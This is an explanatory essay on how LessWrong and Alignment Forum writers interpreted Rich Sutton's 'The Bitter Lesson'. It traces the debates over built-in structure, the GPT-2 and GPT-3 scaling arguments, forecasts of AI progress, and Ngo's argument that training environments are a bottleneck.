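# How LessWrong Read Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

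## What did Sutton argue in March 2019, and how did alignment readers first respond?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the task in the long run. Rich Sutton gave the claim its name and its best-known statement in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay he posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton works on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and was then a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

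Some of the essay's readers came from LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, a problem known as AI alignment. Both sites also carried the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of alignment research. According to the newsletter's EA Forum page, Rohin Shah founded it in 2018, while he was a PhD student at Berkeley, and wrote most of it. Readers on these sites later used Sutton's essay in arguments about how soon general AI would arrive, how much structure designers should put into a system, and whether anyone could understand the result.

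### The essay

Sutton starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He generalises it to say that the cost of a unit of computation, or compute, keeps falling exponentially. As a result, massively more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Yet most researchers, he says, work as if the compute available to their systems were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

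If the price of compute halved every two years (an illustrative rate, not Sutton's), a fixed budget would buy about 32 times as much compute after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Chess knowledge that made a program play as though it had ten times the compute would give its inventor a lead of less than seven years.

Even with falling compute prices, a program with both the chess knowledge and the extra compute might stay ahead forever, so Sutton needs to explain why researchers cannot simply have both. He grants that the two need not conflict, but says they tend to in practice. Time researchers spend on one is time they do not spend on the other, and they become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. Human knowledge also tends to complicate a method, which makes it less able to take advantage of more compute. This last reason is the most important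 to his argument, because a larger or more open-minded team could overcome the other two.

Sutton supports the argument with four cases, beginning with chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used special hardware to search deeply through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had instead tried to capture what people understand about chess. Sutton recalls that they took the result badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. Research on Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search, and Sutton judges all of it irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning also mattered in Go, where programs played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. Sutton groups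 search with learning because both can turn large amounts of extra compute into better performance.

In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer an unseen sequence, such as the words, from an observed one, such as the sound, and which needed much more calculation. The statistical methods won. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, later used even less human knowledge, more compute and huge training sets. In computer vision, researchers had once searched images for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features, a hand-designed description of distinctive points. Neural networks displaced all of these. Sutton says that the networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances, and his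 critics soon emphasised that exception to the pattern. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so once the network learns to detect something in one corner, it can detect it in the others.

From the cases Sutton extracts a sequence of four steps:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. The knowledge helps in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
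3. In the long run progress levels off, and the knowledge even holds it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

The bitterness is that of people who see their favoured approach lose.

Sutton's examples suggest a law of AI research but don't establish one. He picked them himself, gives no figures, and doesn't count the compute-hungry projects that failed. They are also all tasks where anyone can tell whether a program has succeeded. Katherine Bailey raised this point in a reply that the machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed quotes in *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*. She asked whether winning at chess had ever been the goal, or whether researchers chose chess because they believed a machine would have to think as people do to master it. She suspects that the need for a well-defined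 metric almost guarantees that a program can satisfy it without anything people would recognise as intelligence. Her objection does not refute Sutton's claim about performance, but it limits what anyone can infer about minds from victories on fixed tasks.

Sutton concludes that general-purpose methods that keep improving with more compute are very powerful, and that search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit. He also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He therefore argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

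The four cases support the conclusion about methods fairly directly, but the conclusion about minds goes well beyond them. Search may have beaten hand-coded chess knowledge, but that doesn't show that building in simple facts about space is never worthwhile. The vision case even suggests the opposite, because convolution encodes a symmetry, which is that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture.

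The essay does not contain several ideas that readers later associated with it. Sutton gives no date for general AI, and his cases suggest that "eventually" can mean decades. He does not discuss safety or mention GPT-2, the text-generating model that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. He also does not claim that scale alone is enough. He comes closest when he writes that only the leveraging of computation matters in the long run, but leveraging computation requires a method, and in speech recognition he credits both the arrival of massive computation and the discovery of a way to use it.

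### The first responses

AI researchers began arguing about the essay within days, and Dynamically Typed described the debate over the following weeks as lively. Alignment readers were much quieter. In *March 2019 News*, the essayist Gwern (2019) put it at the top of that month's AI links with the description "Compute Beats Clever" and no commentary. A link post on LessWrong reproduced Sutton's text, and the Alignment Forum carried a link titled "The Bitter Lesson".

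Shah gave the essay a proper discussion in number 49 of the Alignment Newsletter. Number 48 went out on 11 March, according to GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative front end for LessWrong, so the weekly schedule puts number 49 about a week later, only days after the essay. The issue opened with research on image classifiers and covered Sutton near the end, under miscellaneous AI. In Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* index on LessWrong, the issue has 23 points and one comment, a single line likening the lesson to evolution and to biological brains. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, which appeared on the site in the same month, has 126 points and 26 comments on GreaterWrong.

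Shah's readers hardly ever commented on anything, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) counted 889 subscribers in early April, more people than he believed worked in the field, but he received a comment on the content only once every three or four weeks. He could not tell whether readers agreed with him or just used the newsletter as a reading list.

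Shah opens the entry by warning that the essay is controversial and that he has mixed summary with opinion. By then Shimon Whiteson, an AI researcher at Oxford, had replied to Sutton in a Twitter thread. Whiteson pointed out that the leading deep-learning systems all contain human knowledge in their structure. Convolutional networks have convolution, and LSTMs, which process sequences such as text or speech, have recurrence, which feeds the network's earlier state back in at each step. As quoted in Dynamically Typed, he calls the history of AI a success story for human knowledge. He says researchers succeeded by the ordinary strategy of trying many things and discarding "the 99% that fail", and that the surviving 1% matters as much as the compute. Shah's summary of the thread also includes two examples from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. These are self-play and Monte Carlo tree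 search, a method that samples possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones.

Shah saw no conflict between the two men. He took the lesson to be that researchers should aim for algorithms that can use large amounts of compute, and that they can be clever and put important knowledge into those algorithms. He thinks that someone applying this criterion before the results came in would have judged much past and current AI research misguided, but would not have rejected any of the major advances, including convolutional networks.

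A test of this kind is useful because a principle that separates winners from losers only after the event cannot guide research. Shah states the outcome without working through an example, but chess and convolution can illustrate it. In a chess program that depends on hand-written rules of strategy, a person must supply every improvement, and more compute will not produce new rules. With convolution, a person supplies one fact once and the network learns everything else, so more layers, more images and longer training all remain useful. The first commenter under Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton made the same distinction, saying that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

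Hidden Markov models would have passed Shah's test in the 1970s because they turned computation into accuracy, but deep learning still replaced them. Passing the test therefore shows only that a method is better placed than its rivals at the time. The reconciliation also obscures a disagreement between Shah and Whiteson. If researchers find the valuable 1% by trying everything and throwing out the rest, they presumably could not have identified it beforehand. Shah thinks they often could have. Both accept that human knowledge has been important, but they disagree about whether anyone can tell the useful kind from the useless kind before scaling it up. Sutton's four cases cannot settle this, because he already knew their outcomes when he wrote about them.

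The reconciliation also keeps Sutton's conclusion about methods but drops much of his conclusion about minds. For example, a researcher who builds a symmetry into a network that scales well meets Shah's criterion but ignores Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out.

Examples from physics suggest that Shah's version is better. Michael Nielsen's notes quote the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems such as lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid. Cranmer says these problems are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the known symmetries. Learning without the symmetries, he says, seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak. These are practitioners' remarks, not controlled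 comparisons, but known symmetries are the kind of structure Sutton wanted to exclude.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied at greater length in *A Better Lesson* on 19 March, six days after Sutton's essay. He thought Sutton was wrong on six counts. He also reported that designing structure for the task had been much more popular than Sutton's view at a two-day deep-learning workshop the week before. Shah does not mention Brooks, but Shah's reading of Sutton can answer some of Brooks's objections.

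Shah's reading easily answers Brooks's objection about convolution. Brooks says that people designed the front end of these networks to handle objects anywhere in the frame, and that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation in training. Shah would agree and call convolution the right sort of knowledge to include. The same answer covers Brooks's complaint that most machine-learning problems still need a person to design the network and its training regime, provided that the design leaves room for growth.

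Shah's criterion is harder to apply to colour. Brooks cites a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People do not make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour under changing light, an ability called colour constancy. Tens of millions of training images had not given the network that ability. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or they could collect and label a far larger training set. Brooks insists that the second option builds in human knowledge just as much as the first, and that counting it as learning is "sleight of hand", since the intellectual work has only moved somewhere else. Under Shah's criterion, a colour stage might rule out only wrong answers, as convolution does, or it might discard information that a larger network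 could have used, and it is hard to know which without building both. Shah also does not say whether labelling counts as putting in human knowledge.

Brooks's remaining objections concern the resources that learning requires, and they challenge Sutton's premise that computation will keep getting cheaper, which Shah takes for granted. Networks learn from as many as billions of examples where a person may need a handful, and only very large companies can afford to train many of these networks. Brooks reports that some computer architects see the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Power is also a limit, since a self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for computation and a human brain needs 20. If compute stopped getting cheaper, Sutton's argument would lose its basis, and a researcher who followed Shah's criterion would be preparing for resources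 that never came.

But Brooks measures computation per chip and Sutton measures it per unit of cost, and these can diverge because buyers can use more chips or better-suited ones. Brooks anticipated the move to special-purpose chips, but objected that they tie the hardware to one network structure and that designing them again takes human ingenuity. He concludes that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. That is a fair demand on anyone choosing a method today, but it does not contradict Sutton's claim about which methods end up performing best.

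Shah makes a similar allowance, noting that Sutton writes as someone who wants the most general capabilities possible. He says anyone who needs a reliable system now should embed domain knowledge, because it improves performance, but should expect a better system with less of it to appear eventually. A builder of small robots on a tight power budget is in that position, so Brooks and Sutton disagree partly because they have different time frames in mind.

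Shah disagrees outright with the essay only about data. He complains that Sutton does not acknowledge its importance, which is nearly right, since Sutton mentions huge training sets only once, in the passage on speech. Shah attributes recent progress to fields where the data had long existed or a simulator could produce it, and where someone finally applied enough engineering effort and compute to make use of it. Compute was growing much faster than data, so the visible successes would cluster where compute had been the bottleneck, and an observer who looked only at those successes would underrate data.

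Sutton's cases support this rather well. Chess search needs little beyond the rules, and a Go program can produce its own games by playing against itself, so neither could run short of data. Speech and vision did need recordings and images, and deep learning succeeded there once people had collected enough of them. The four cases therefore cannot show what more compute would achieve in a field where examples are scarce and nobody can simulate them, though this does not affect the comparison between general methods and hand-built ones. Shah treats data as a resource that can run out, whereas Brooks treats it as a form of human knowledge. Sutton himself came close to Brooks's description in 2025, when he said that language models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge (quoted in Rogers, 2026, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*).

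## Did GPT-2 and GPT-3 show that scale would bring general AI soon?

GPT-2 gave readers of Sutton's essay a current example to argue about. The AI laboratory OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet it could also answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way. A week later, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* presented it as a breakthrough on Slate Star Codex, a blog whose readership overlapped with LessWrong's. The blog later called GPT-2 a step towards general intelligence, as The Gradient's critical essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* noted.

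Some readers were already extrapolating to larger models. On 21 March 2019, eight days after Sutton's essay, a LessWrong commenter guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The commenter was right about the year and the size, but wrongly expected GPT-3 to handle pictures too.

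At the end of 2019, Gwern named scaling as the year's theme in *2019 News* and thought it was no coincidence that "The Bitter Lesson" had been the most discussed editorial on deep learning. His examples included GPT-2 and the game-playing programs AlphaStar and MuZero. Going further than Sutton, he wrote that it looked more likely every year that general AI would come from training a very large number of simple units for a long time on varied tasks, without hand-built modules.

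The newsletter's section "What progress?" was about why so few people had seen this coming. In a surviving draft of the section, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern describes a "sweet shortcut" as the counterpart to the bitter lesson. While compute is weak and data scarce, researchers can always get better results by adding prior knowledge. The most general methods therefore do worst early on and lose their funding, and their record of failure makes funding them again look foolish. This pattern ends only when hardware becomes so cheap that researchers with almost no money can afford the many failed attempts it takes to find the right techniques.

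This is a plausible account of Sutton's pattern, but it makes a poor track record hard to interpret, because a general method that will never work looks the same as one that will work once hardware is cheaper. Gwern was more careful here than in the newsletter's overview, and wrote only of a "nontrivial possibility" that deep learning, with further tweaks and reinforcement learning, would scale to human level.

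By this point readers were running together three claims that need different evidence:

- **The bitter lesson.** This is Sutton's claim about which methods win in the long run, and it has no date.
- **The scaling hypothesis.** Simple neural networks, trained at large enough scale on varied data, will become generally intelligent.
- **The budget claim.** Somebody can afford that scale soon.

GPT-2 was another example supporting the bitter lesson. It also lent some support to the scaling hypothesis, because it showed abilities that nobody had trained it for. But it was almost no evidence for the budget claim, since nobody knew how much more scale general intelligence would take.

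### What the scaling law predicts

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which quantified the impression that bigger was better. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute used for training, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's shape, such as its width or depth, hardly mattered within a wide range.

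*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scaling exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. If nothing else is in short supply, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. Ten times as many parameters would therefore cut the loss by about 16%, and a hundred times as many would cut it by about 30%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many.

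The loss curve is smooth and predictable, but following it takes a lot of compute. The trend also cannot continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can remove the loss this causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a constant floor to the formula. It also treats the whole law as a local fit to experiments, since the slope can differ between settings.

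Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its loss curve. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any human reader would notice the mistake, but a model that always gets such pronouns right lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses. A model's abilities can therefore change a lot while its loss barely changes, and a large change in loss may come mostly from learning spelling and common phrases.

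### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Gwern pointed out that this was only about twice the 1,860 that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. He had expected the scaling curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, but they had not.

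GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Its arithmetic results were the most striking. Versions with up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got more than half right, and the full model got all of them right. The loss curve had not indicated that accuracy would jump like this.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* grew out of Gwern's newsletter for May 2020. He has since revised it, with one passage dated 26 October 2020 and an editorial note from October 2025, so the current page doesn't only reflect what he thought that spring. His central argument is that people's writing depends on logic, causes and other minds. In his account, a model that predicts text learns letter frequencies first, then words, then grammar, and after that it can improve only by learning what the text is about. Gwern asks how anyone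 could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted every passage as well as a person could.

He admits that this had never convinced him by itself, because it felt "too much like a magic trick". A large enough model might have needed more text than exists, or a computer nobody could build. GPT-3 changed his mind by showing large gains for a few million dollars. Those gains are good evidence that the method had not stalled, but they don't show how far it still had to go. Gwern acknowledges this in a short Q&A, where he asks what a still larger model would learn and answers that he doesn't know, and knows of nobody who does.

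His arithmetic there seems to contain a slip. He says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what a further fall of about 30% would bring. But the first figure is in bits (base-2 logarithms) and the second appears to be in nats (natural logarithms). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was nearer 25%. If anything, this helps his case, because the step he projected for a model with up to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would then be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, rather than a good deal smaller, as he had presented it.

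### The overhang

Andy Jones published the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?* in late July 2020. An overhang exists when the resources for a far stronger AI system are already available but nobody has used them yet. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

Jones argued mainly that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could easily afford to spend a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute and $10 million in labour, while the three companies together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Compute might also get much cheaper. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day and gave $25 as a useful lower bound. At that price, a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would need only about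 $9 million of compute, though he suspected that other bottlenecks would keep costs from falling nearly that far.

Jones went through the possible bottlenecks. OpenAI expected its scaling laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Engineers knew how to connect 500 chips for a training run, but connecting 500,000 would be harder. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a run 100 times larger would take roughly a full quarter's output. Text looked plentiful, since the world's 130 million books would supply more than 10 trillion words. None of these points depended on the scaling hypothesis being true. Jones said that if a model 1,000 times larger did not clearly challenge people, progress would probably slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement.

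A commenter asked why Google had not already built a model like GPT-3, since it had invented the transformer, the network design GPT-3 used. Gwern replied that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware and the budgets but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. He said researchers could either "swallow the bitter lesson" and budget tens of millions for compute, or write a tweet explaining that GPT-3 was a dead end, and he expected most of them to write the tweet. Sutton had also described researchers as attached to their own methods. But a researcher with good reasons for doubting GPT-3 would have written the same tweet, so the tweet would not be enough to show that kind of attachment.

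Nine months later, nobody had announced a project with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and said that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a project 10 times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months of the post, but thought one 100 times larger was very unlikely. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 about as strongly as he had, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety. He stood by his claim that companies could afford far larger training runs, but persuading them to pay had turned out to be much harder than he had expected.

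### A dissent about what lower loss buys

The most detailed objection on LessWrong came from nostalgebraist (2021), who had been enthusiastic about GPT-2 from the start. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, he accepted that loss would keep falling as compute and data grew, perhaps to the minimum set by the text itself, and that a model which had learned every pattern in its text would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that falling loss made models smarter fast enough to matter. The enthusiasts were right to pay attention if a noticeable gain took ten times the compute, but if it took 10^100 times, the falling loss would never matter to anyone.

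The enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought they were measuring this badly. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. So either the prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had improved it very little.

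He also used experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation and sometimes just repeated the French. GPT-3 could already translate well, and the examples seemed to clarify what the user wanted. A clear instruction worked just as well. If larger models scored higher, they could therefore be better at identifying the task, doing it, or both.

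This is a strong criticism of the evidence people had in 2020, but it doesn't fit the arithmetic results well, as nostalgebraist acknowledged. He drafted the post in July 2021 and no longer endorsed all of it when he published it that November. He added a note that in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, some abilities rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

He also made forecasts specific enough to score. He predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

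### How the forecasts fared

nostalgebraist was wrong about how well language models would come to reason. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. But these models were not simply larger copies of GPT-3, because developers had also trained them with reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist's narrower doubt about what lower loss achieves by itself was therefore never cleanly tested.

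Gwern also misjudged how companies would respond to GPT-3. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of it, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". That still looked right in October 2020, when he noted that no new model had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. But by May 2022, several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, and DeepMind and Google Brain were giving priority to scaling, Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*.

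He then made a similar mistake, predicting that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to powerful models. In a later note he calls this his "most important wrong prediction", because the launch of ChatGPT panicked those companies into competing. In October 2025 he added "Roughly, yes" to the passage in *The Scaling Hypothesis* where he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, although by his own account ChatGPT was the trigger. Jones and Gwern had both judged correctly that the money was available, but Jones had expected companies to react much sooner than they did, and Gwern had doubted that they would react on this scale.

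Neither Gwern nor nostalgebraist gave a date for general AI that we can now check. Gwern came closest when he endorsed the roboticist Hans Moravec's old estimate that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s, but that was a forecast about hardware. The best available measure of progress towards general ability comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software, and a 50% success rate falls short of what most employers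 would accept, but progress like this is much closer to what the enthusiasts expected in 2020 than to what nostalgebraist expected.

Todd's wider review supports the same conclusion. He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did so by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Scepticism about the pace of AI therefore led to larger errors than optimism in this period, but the forecasts were made long after GPT-3, so they aren't evidence that its early admirers reasoned well.

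### Compute or better algorithms?

GPT-3 is the strongest evidence for the importance of compute, since OpenAI kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 and made it much larger. Gwern concluded in 2022 that deep learning's progress was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". For example, he had once been interested in automated searches for better network designs, but now thought they wasted compute compared with enlarging a standard model.

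Some ways of "making better use of hardware" are algorithmic, however. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most new compute into larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended increasing the two about equally, roughly 3.2 times each, which meant that the giant models of the day had been trained on too little text. The two teams disagreed partly because they counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position, while DeepMind included them. Following the newer rule produced a better model for the same money, so some of GPT-3's 117-fold increase in parameters had been a poor use of compute.

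Gwern's own follow-up has other examples. He says nobody expected diffusion models, which work by removing noise step by step, to take over image generation as they did, and he reports striking gains from having language models write out their reasoning. Irpan (2020) had drawn attention to the ordinary tools of research in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He wrote that extra processors are useless if the code cannot use them, and that in a surprising number of applications most of the benefit comes from better data management.

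These improvements matter most to the budget claim. Gwern thought that even the older recurrent networks would probably have worked at GPT-3's scale, and that transformers were mainly more efficient. Even if he was right, a design that needs a tenth of the compute helps a developer as much as a tenfold increase in budget, and could bring a result forward by years.

On the latest evidence, methods deserve a larger share of the credit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (November 2026) used figures that OpenAI published on how well its base models predict its own code to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under a simple power law, compute that had been doubling every year would have to start growing 128-fold a year to produce such a change.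 More relevant training data could explain part of it, but better algorithms probably explain a good deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) adds that AI itself could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happens, the better algorithms will themselves be partly a product of compute, and it will be much harder to say which of the two deserves the credit.

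## Does the lesson rule out built-in structure, and are language models an example of it?

Applying the bitter lesson to a new system requires deciding how much built-in structure the lesson allows. On the strictest reading, designers should build in nothing and leave everything to search and learning. Under Shah's milder 2019 test, any structure is acceptable if it lets the system keep improving as compute grows. A third reading allows designers to build in powerful learning mechanisms, but all knowledge of the subject has to come from training.

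The transformer, GPT-3's network design, shows the difference between these readings fairly well. It treats a text as a sequence of words and word fragments. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions, and the network calculates how much weight to give each of them. People designed this mechanism, called attention, and chose how to represent word order, but they did not build in nouns, verbs or rules of agreement.

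Under the severe reading, the transformer violates the lesson because people designed it. The same is true of every other network, so this reading can't help anyone choose between them. Sutton doesn't hold this view, since he wants researchers to build in methods of discovery. Rogers describes a similar "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, and doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to it.

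The transformer is acceptable under the other two readings, Shah's test and the machinery-only reading. A transformer with separate weights for each part of speech would pass Shah's test if larger versions kept improving, but it would fail the machinery-only reading because it contains grammar. Sutton's text is closer to the machinery-only reading, because he wanted to leave out even simple ideas about space and objects. AI developers seem to have adopted something nearer to Shah's. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, reports that researchers at the leading edge of language modelling routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation.

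### Is the limit in the network or in its task?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* on LessWrong on 17 July 2020, about seven weeks after GPT-3 appeared. The post draws a consequence from the machinery-only reading. If designers put little content into a network, what it learns depends mainly on its environment, meaning the game, simulation or text it trains on and the feedback it gets there. The choice of environment could therefore hold back general AI even when compute and algorithms are plentiful.

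Ngo contrasted two hypotheses. The first is that "easy paths" are common, so many environments will push a capable network towards general intelligence. The second is that paths are "hard", and most environments will leave the network stuck with narrow skills, even where a general intelligence would score better, because no sequence of small improvements leads to general intelligence. He took the hard-paths hypothesis seriously because researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, and each time they got a program that was good at one game.

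Ngo considered human evolution as a possible counterexample, since nobody designed our environment to make us intelligent. He argued that our existence doesn't show how lucky we were, because only a species whose environment had produced intelligence could ask the question. He suggested imagining that other animals had as many neurons as people, without the extra weight or energy use, but kept their present bodies. He expected that most of them wouldn't reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws even after a hundred million years, for reasons such as living alone or being unable to handle complex tools. This is only an intuition about an experiment nobody can run, and Ngo conceded that our shared ancestry with other animals weakens it further.

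One commenter objected that environments were not limiting progress, since nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator and OpenAI had not used all of GPT-3's training text even once. Ngo replied that he was concerned with the coming decades. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the compute and algorithms ten years ahead of their time would know what to train on. He also suggested that someone could go through GPT-3's training text and mark which passages were well reasoned.

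Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought the problem with GPT-3 was its architecture rather than its environment. Since transformers learn more than simpler networks from the same text, he thought a future design might learn to reason from it. He expected that design to be closer to probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model as a program with random choices and the computer works backwards from the data to the likely causes. He thought that reasoning requires a system to generate and test candidate explanations while it is running, and that trained transformers of any size did not do this.

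Ngo replied that the content still comes from the environment. He accepted that later networks might reason because they were generally more powerful, but not that people would design one with a specific bias towards reasoning. He took Sutton to be arguing against designing in such biases. He saw Deep Blue's chess as evidence that a system can master a task people associate with intelligence without needing much of it. GPT-3's fluency, arguably achieved without any reasoning, was to him weaker evidence of the same kind.

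Shah largely agreed with Ngo. He doubted that a somewhat better architecture would produce general intelligence from text prediction unless its designers built a lot of information into it, but he did not rule out that a much larger transformer might learn to reason from text alone. His timelines had been relatively long, in large part because hard paths were possible, and he had already shortened them because of GPT-3's generality. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

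Developers then ran something close to the experiment these three were discussing, keeping the transformer but changing the task. After training on text, a model now attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that one model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The FrontierMath results of 2026 went well beyond that.

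This is strong evidence against Byrnes's claim that no transformer could reason, whatever its size. He was right that a system benefits from working through a problem while it runs. Patel describes models that write out one approach to a problem, reject it as conceptually wrong and start again, which looks much like generating an explanation and testing it. But the models learned to do this within a general-purpose network, which nobody had to replace with a probabilistic program.

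Ngo and Shah did better, since a new task produced reasoning that text prediction had produced only weakly. But it is hard to tell how much of that reasoning came from the new task. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the correct answers that a model sometimes gives, and Patel argues that text prediction makes a model right some of the time. So the text must have taught these models something that rewards could build on. Training the same network on the same problems without any text would not settle the question, because the network would hardly ever produce a correct proof to learn from.

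Ngo's worry about running out of useful environments also seems more justified now than it did in 2020. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He considers this a bad sign, because a system that learned as people do would not need training on such skills in advance. We would expect to see this supply chain if paths to general intelligence were fairly hard. According to Rogers, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever also argues that training in these environments needs more knowledge engineering than training on text. Brooks's complaint about labelled images applies to designed tasks too, since developers put a lot of thought into what the network practises, even though they have kept grammar and mathematics out of the network itself.

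### The case for hybrids

*The bitter lesson is wrong*, a LessWrong post from around 2022, defends built-in structure more directly. The writer accepts that scale eventually overtakes any fixed level of performance that people reach with specialised knowledge, but thinks it is a mistake to discard the knowledge then, because combining it with scale would do better still.

Sorting is the post's best example. Quicksort puts a list in order by repeatedly splitting it into smaller parts, and it is much faster than simple methods on long lists. On very short lists a simple method is faster, so practical versions of quicksort switch to one when the parts are small. Every long list gets split into short ones, so the switch saves time however long the list is. It doesn't change how running time grows with the length of the list, but a program that is always, say, 20% faster is worth having.

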